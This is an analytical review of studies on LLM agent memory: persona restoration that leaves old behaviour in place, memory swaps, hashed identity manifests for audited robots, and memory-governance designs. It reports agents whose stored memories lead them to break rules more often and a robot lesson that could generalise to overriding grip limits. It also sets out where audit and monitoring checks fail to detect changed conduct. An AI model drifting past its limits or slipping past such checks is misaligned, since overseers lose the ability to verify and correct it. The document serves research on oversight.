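The restored agent may have been doing what the user had asked for. Its memories recorded requests for fast answers with few caveats, and a careful assistant might well respect such requests. The result could therefore have occurred even if the agent had not kept an older view of itself.

The missing control is an agent that has the careful description and the same memories from the start. If those memories were word for word the same, its prompt would match the restored agent's. The model keeps nothing between calls, so this agent should also score about 5.4 for decisive style, even though it never had the earlier, decisive description. That description can have a lasting effect only by changing what goes into memory.

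Testing for that effect would require a careful agent to go through the same five conversations and build its own memory. If it also scored about 5.4, the user's requests would explain the result. If it scored close to the control's 2.0, the decisive description must have influenced what the other agent stored.

Tallam's practical warning holds in either case, because restoring the description did not restore the behaviour. But the evidence comes from one small model, five tasks and a single author. It also does not show that a former self-description remains in memory.

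### A second experiment with neutral memories

Tallam followed up with a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten new tasks and 240 answers. The pilot measured how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task, instead of using a judge. One measure counted the character edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the second compared their meanings using embeddings. The hysteresis ratios were 0.92 and 0.95 for edits, and 0.78 and 0.80 for meaning.

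These are weaker replications than they look, because the memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 questions and answers about software. It was the same whichever description the agent had, so the decisive description could not have influenced it. The "restored" agent's prompt contained the careful description and 50 unrelated exchanges, the same as the prompt of an agent that had never changed. The high ratios therefore can't come from anything the agent stored while it was decisive.

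Another possible cause is that GPT-4o mini imitated the short answers in its memory. Its answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the restoration. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change in context. The measures also record how far an answer is from the control but not in which direction, so a restored answer could be far from the control without being decisive.

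The pilot also has no estimate of ordinary variation, because it compares the control only with itself, which gives a distance of zero. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how large such variation can be. A coding agent with a memory reminder solved four more of 48 tasks than one without, but on 50 new tasks it solved 18, while the agent without the reminder solved 23. On part of the first set, two runs of the agent without the reminder differed by 6.3 percentage points, as much as the apparent benefit of memory.

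Tallam plans a larger study of 2,700 answers with two extra conditions. One restores the description and clears the memory, which, as Tallam points out, makes the prompt identical to the control's. The other uses irrelevant text of the same length as the memory, which could show whether any added text has the same effect. Neither condition has a careful agent gather its own memories.

### Stored preferences without an edited self-description

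Other experiments make the explanation based on user preferences more plausible. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

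The researchers measured the share of important settings that each model changed for the worse compared with its choices without memory. With no edits to any self-description, the average was 38% to 83% with memories of this kind, depending on the model, and 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

The scenarios were worst cases that the researchers had refined to produce as large an effect as possible. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memories and the settings. After the researchers removed this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Tallam's memories were direct requests about how to do the work, so it would be surprising if they had no influence.

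Memories of past events can have a similar effect. *Shachi* (2025) moved GPT-4o mini agents from two other simulations into a test of cognitive biases without clearing their memories. The agents' biases shifted in ways that depended on which simulation they had come from.

### Exchanging memories between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues separated persona and memory more thoroughly in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026). They ran a simulated society of 50 agents with ordinary personas and added one with a strongly authoritarian persona. The personas stayed fixed, but the agents wrote their own memories. They then gave 20 ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memories, gave the authoritarian agent ordinary memories, and tested every combination of persona and memory on 40 tasks.

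| Persona | Memories | Distance from the average ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

An agent with an ordinary persona and authoritarian memories is much like Tallam's restored agent. The hysteresis ratio's formula gives (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) ≈ 0.59 for this agent, meaning that about 59% of the authoritarian agent's distance remained. The similarity to Tallam's 0.68 means little because the two experiments measured different things.

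This is better evidence that memories an agent writes itself can affect its behaviour independently of its persona. It still does not show why, because the authoritarian agent had both a different character and different conversations, and its memories reflected both differences. All the authoritarian memories also came from one agent running on one model in one simulated world.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents and restarted the simulation. One of the agents addressed 1,148 messages to other agents in the next 24 hours, compared with 53 in a run without the swap. When they swapped only the personas, the two agents' activity levels changed, but their balance of public posts and direct messages hardly changed.

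Eko's persona also seems to have had little influence on its choice of activities. When Cloos and colleagues reran five agents without the persona file and with a shorter system prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents did.

### A restoration that worked

Restoring an agent's old self-description can work while its history stays in place. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 in a modified version of OpenClaw. One day it began to refer to Paul as someone else and told its user that it could not message them. The program had been sending Paul's persona only at the start of each session, so later prompts contained the conversation without the persona.

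Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 37 of 40 sessions in which the persona was missing after the first turn and the agent had done one or more automated check-ins. The fault never occurred in 20 sessions where every prompt included the persona. In one test, putting the persona back made the agent speak as Paul again in all ten sessions. Another test removed and restored the persona within a single conversation, and the agent spoke as Paul again in all five sessions.

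This result differs from Tallam's for at least two reasons. Paul's history supported the persona that Fraile Navarro restored, whereas the memories in Tallam's experiment encouraged behaviour that the careful description discouraged. Fraile Navarro also measured who the agent thought it was, while Tallam measured how it gave advice, and an agent could identify by its old name and still give hasty advice about security patches.

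### Removing the memories that cause the change

If the memories keep the old behaviour from returning, someone has to remove or correct them as well. Clearing everything would return Tallam's agent to the control condition, but a working assistant would also lose anything useful it had learned, possibly including its record of preferences that its user still holds.

*MeClear* (2026) tries to remove only the entries that cause a task to fail. Testing entries one at a time can miss the cause when several have the same effect. For example, deleting any one of Tallam's five requests would leave four similar ones. MeClear therefore estimates each entry's effect across many combinations of entries. It left 14.8% of the failed tasks unrepaired, compared with 40.5% for removing entries one at a time. Because these were task failures, it is unknown whether the method could restore an agent's character.

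Few systems have any way to reverse the consequences of a bad memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in long-running agents, found such a method in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo an action outside the agent, such as a payment it has already made, are even rarer.

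## Keeping learned facts out of the agent's identity record

In Tallam's experiment, memories gathered under one self-description kept affecting the agent after the earlier description was back in its prompt. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the description and the memories apart from the start. The record that defines the agent is frozen, and the agent learns only through a table of facts, which an ordinary program computes from the log. No language model writes to this table, whereas Dixit and colleagues used a program to extract failures from a log but still had a language model write the diagnosis.

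Qin and colleagues have in mind robots in hospitals, factories and warehouses. Auditors and insurers approve a particular robot and later need to know whether it is still the one they approved. If the robot rewrote its prompt every time it learned something, it would need a new approval each time.

### The manifest, the log, the table and the planner

The identity manifest is a fixed record of what defines the agent. The program computes a cryptographic hash from it, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the manifest changes. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a second text with that hash is practically impossible, so an auditor who has written down the hash can check that the manifest is unchanged without rereading it.

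The consolidation paper counts seven inputs to the hash. *ICAN-Deploy*, a related paper by Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), lists six: the prompt that governs behaviour, two policy files, the names of the robot's skills, a persona assigned by the operator, and the version of the control software. For an OpenClaw agent, the manifest would include SOUL.md and exclude MEMORY.md. A dated series of these hashes would have shown when MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md changed, but not who changed it.

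The event log is append-only, so the program can add entries but not edit them. The fact table holds what the program has worked out from the log. The planner, which may be a language model, reads the table and proposes actions, but it can't write to the table or the manifest.

### From fifteen grasps to one fact

In the paper's main example, a robot spends a week picking up glass cups. It fails three times with a grip force of 15 newtons (N) and succeeds twelve times with 25 N. The program turns these events into a fact as follows:

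1. Read. It selects the log entries added since its last run.
2. Extract. It copies the skill, the object, the environment, the force, the outcome and the reason for any failure. It skips entries that contain only free text.
3. Group. It collects entries with the same skill, object and environment, which puts all 15 grasps together.
4. Aggregate. It computes the success rate, 12/15 = 0.80, and summarises the forces.
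5. Store. It writes one row: for glass cups, use 25 N, with confidence 0.83 from 15 observations.

The program then adds a record of the run to the log. Before the next grasp, the planner can put the fact into its prompt.

The paper's figure gives different counts for the same example. It shows three failures at 5 N, one at 15 N and twelve successes at 25 N. That makes 16 attempts, but the resulting fact still has 15 observations.

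Qin and colleagues give no formula for the confidence value. They say only that it should rise with the number of observations and fall with their variance, and they argue that the exact formula matters less than making uncertainty visible. The 0.83 is not the success rate, which is 0.80 with the counts in the text and 0.75 with those in the figure. They don't explain how the program arrives at 25 N. The average force over all 15 attempts is (3 · 15 + 12 · 25) / 15 = 23 N, so the program presumably uses either the average of the successful attempts or the median of all 15.

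### Provenance as an audit trail

Each fact includes the version of the rule that produced it and a pointer to the last event that supported it. To find the other 14 grasps, a reviewer gets the range of log entries from the record of the run and picks out the grasps of glass cups in that range. If the fact built up over several runs, the reviewer repeats this for each run.

Smallville's reflections also included citations to their evidence, but a model chose what to cite and what to conclude. In Qin and colleagues' system, the same entries and the same rule always produce the same fact, so a reviewer can recompute it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring every memory to have a complete record of its origins that a reviewer can query directly. With Qin and colleagues' trail, the reviewer has to do some of the tracing. The trail also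 depends on keeping the log, and they mention that the system may delete old events when it runs out of space, which could leave a fact in place after its evidence is gone.

Software changes can break such a trail too. IBM's memory system lost its support counts because one step copied only a fixed list of fields. Jayaram and colleagues now compare the total support before and after each merge and use an automatic test to catch any loss.

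### Why the hash stays the same

The argument takes only a few lines. Let M be the manifest, E the event log and S the fact table. The hash is

h = SHA256(M)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the facts are

S = f(E)

where f is the counting program. Since f writes only to S, and S is not part of M, running f leaves M as it was. The same M gives the same h, however often the program runs.

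Qin and colleagues checked this on 100 log entries. The hash began with 5f6c5afc before and after the program ran. When they edited the manifest's record of the robot's skills, the hash changed to one beginning with c778ffff.

The argument is sound, but it depends only on where the facts are stored. If a language model wrote "I should take more risks" into the same table, the hash would not change either. OpenClaw could offer the same guarantee by hashing SOUL.md and leaving out MEMORY.md. Separately, the counting rule makes the facts reproducible.

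### A fixed certificate and changing conduct

The planner reads the facts, so the robot's behaviour still changes. Qin and colleagues intend this. They write that a robot should behave measurably differently in its 52nd week than in its first, and they call such a robot "operationally changed" but not "identity-changed". The unchanged hash shows that nobody has altered the manifest, but not that the robot still acts as it did when the auditor approved it.

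They object to Reflexion because, they argue, a verbal lesson strong enough to change behaviour also changes the agent's identity. But a success rate in the planner's prompt can change behaviour too, so the objection also applies to their own agent's learned facts, unless identity means only what is in the manifest. Their stronger safeguard is a separate layer that checks every action the planner proposes, whatever facts are in its prompt.

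That layer matters because a general rule drawn from a harmless experience can still exceed the robot's limits. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes. The same lesson would break a safety rule if it were generalised into "override grip limits when uncertain".

Memory can also make an agent behave worse even when its instructions stay the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* found that agents with memory broke rules more often than agents without it, and did so more as they accumulated experience. Shuffling the order of the experiences suggested that their content was mainly responsible. A manifest hash would have stayed the same throughout, so checking conduct requires a behavioural test. One example is *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent acts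 in line with its declared identity and explicitly excludes cryptographic identity.

The manifest leaves out more than learned facts. In *ICAN-Deploy*, the hash covers the names of skills but not their versions, so an operator can replace "grasp" 1.0.0 with "grasp" 1.1.0 under the same certificate. None of the six listed inputs identifies the planner's model either.

### The synthetic test

Qin and colleagues used a simulation, with no robot or language model, to test how useful the facts were. They put 250 invented grasps into the log, 200 of glass cups with an 80% success rate and 50 of unknown objects with a 20% success rate. A simple rule stood in for the planner and made 1,000 decisions about whether to attempt a grasp. When it used the facts, it attempted only grasps with a confidence of at least 0.5. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds, each producing a different set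 of random outcomes.

| Planner | Attempts | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, attempts everything | 1,000 | 497.5 | 502.5 |
| Confidence set to 1.0 for both objects | 1,000 | 510.2 | 489.8 |
| Recorded success rates | 544.4 | 109.7 | 434.7 |
| Success rates adjusted towards 0.5 | 544.4 | 109.7 | 434.7 |

(The last column is the difference between the two before it.)

The main result is 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than the planner that had no memory, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.0% to 81.5%. The abstract calls the baseline "calibrated", but the calibrated planner is the one in the last row of the table, which used the facts. The 79.8% is the average of the ten separate reductions, while calculating the reduction from the averages in the table gives 77.9%.

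The researchers calibrated each success rate by adding ten hypothetical attempts to the record, half of them successful. One success in ten attempts becomes (1 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.30. The glass cup's 12 in 15 would become 0.68, so this formula doesn't explain the 0.83 either. Calibration didn't change the result because each object stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff as before. With a cutoff of 0.3, the planner again attempted everything and the benefit disappeared.

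The test shows that the program's numbers can guide a simple decision. But much of the result follows from the set-up, because a planner that skips the harder object will fail less often. The planner also succeeded about 68 fewer times per 1,000 decisions, which could matter if someone needs the objects moved.

The planner also can't detect when unknown objects become easier to grasp. Once it stops attempting them, the log gets no new evidence and the low rate stays in the table, as with the invented office agent that stopped trying to book large rooms. Facts in this design don't lose confidence with age. Even if an upgrade made every grasp succeed, the robot would need 30 successes in a row to raise the cumulative rate from 10 in 50 to 40 in 80, which is the 0.5 required before it will attempt to grasp an unknown object.

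Qin and colleagues have not yet tried the program on logs from working robots. They have also postponed the web interface meant to give the planner read-only access.

### What a counting rule cannot write

The program can record counts, success rates, typical settings and common reasons for failure. It could write "I tend to avoid hard conversations" only if someone first defined a hard conversation and an act of avoidance, then had the agent log both as separate fields. According to *Always-On Agents*, typical agent logs store text without a source or timestamp, so the program would find little to count in most existing agents' logs.

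The robot can therefore learn about its abilities but not about its character or values. Everything in its manifest about those comes from people. This rules out the kind of self-revision that MicroVerse's agents carried out, even when the revision would be accurate.

Counting still requires interpretation, because someone has to decide how to group the events. Suppose the office agent from earlier used such a program. If the program groups booking attempts by room size, it finds no successes in three attempts to book a large room and one success in one attempt to book a small room. If it groups them by time, it finds no successes in three attempts shortly after nine and one success in one attempt in the afternoon. Both counts are correct, but they suggest different explanations. In Qin and colleagues' design, the programmer chooses the grouping in advance for every fact of that kind.

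In a proposed later version, a language model would write facts that counting can't capture, such as the need to move slowly when the operator mentions a fragile cup. Each fact would record the model and prompt that produced it, and the planner would not see it until a person had approved it. The system would also flag any fact that contradicted the counts. This version has not been built, because the same log could produce different facts each time and an auditor could not inspect the model's reasoning the way they could inspect a rule.

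### SSGM: checks around a model that rewrites its memory

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a design that lets the language model keep rewriting its memory but surrounds it with checks. In the paper's example of how rewriting can distort memory, a user likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the memory states that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

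They measure this kind of drift as

δ(M_T, K_true) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true))

Here M_T is the memory after T updates (not the manifest), and K_true is what the memory ought to contain. E turns each into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A similarity of 0.9 means a drift of 0.1. Nobody has a perfect K_true, so Lam and colleagues suggest using the raw log instead.

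The formula measures a difference in meaning, which may or may not be harmful. *TrajWiki* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the first and latest versions of its memories, and finds that similarity also falls when a memory simply covers more events. In a large memory, one dangerous sentence might hardly affect the score. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead measures a memory's effect on behaviour, by comparing what an agent does when the memory is intact and when it is neutralised. It looks first at the next action, then at security and the outcome of the task.

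SSGM has three main checks:

- Before storing a statement, the system tests whether it contradicts a protected set of core facts. If so, it rejects the statement.
- Before showing a memory to the agent, it checks the memory's source, the reader's permission and how recently the memory was in use.
- From time to time, it replays the raw log and corrects the memory against it.

The first check would catch few false reflections. For example, "I cannot book rooms for large groups" contradicts a core fact only if the core facts cover large bookings. The check could also reject true changes. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house, but they have no method for telling such an update from drift. The recency check has the same weakness as Smallville's score, because a false belief that the agent uses every day always counts as recent.

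Replaying the log does more to limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates could reach T · ε. If the system replays the log to correct the memory every N updates, the error is at most N · ε plus whatever error the correction leaves. With ε = 0.001, the error could reach 1.0 after 1,000 updates without corrections, but only 0.05 plus the leftover error with a correction every 50 updates.

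The proof assumes that the leftover error stays small, which is the hardest condition to meet. A model that rereads the log may draw the same false conclusion again, or lose details as it writes, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

Errors may not add up steadily either. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) reports a test of another memory system over 20 rounds of consolidation. The hallucination rate in new entries stayed at about a quarter, while recall of rare facts and answer quality fell by 12–13%.

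Lam and colleagues ran no experiments. They call SSGM a conceptual framework and leave three predictions for others to test: the checks will limit drift, reduce leaks between users, and slow the agent down. No test of the whole design seems to have appeared since. They suggest testing drift with LongMemEval, a benchmark of how well chat assistants remember past conversations, so even a good result would be little evidence that an agent's description of itself stays accurate.
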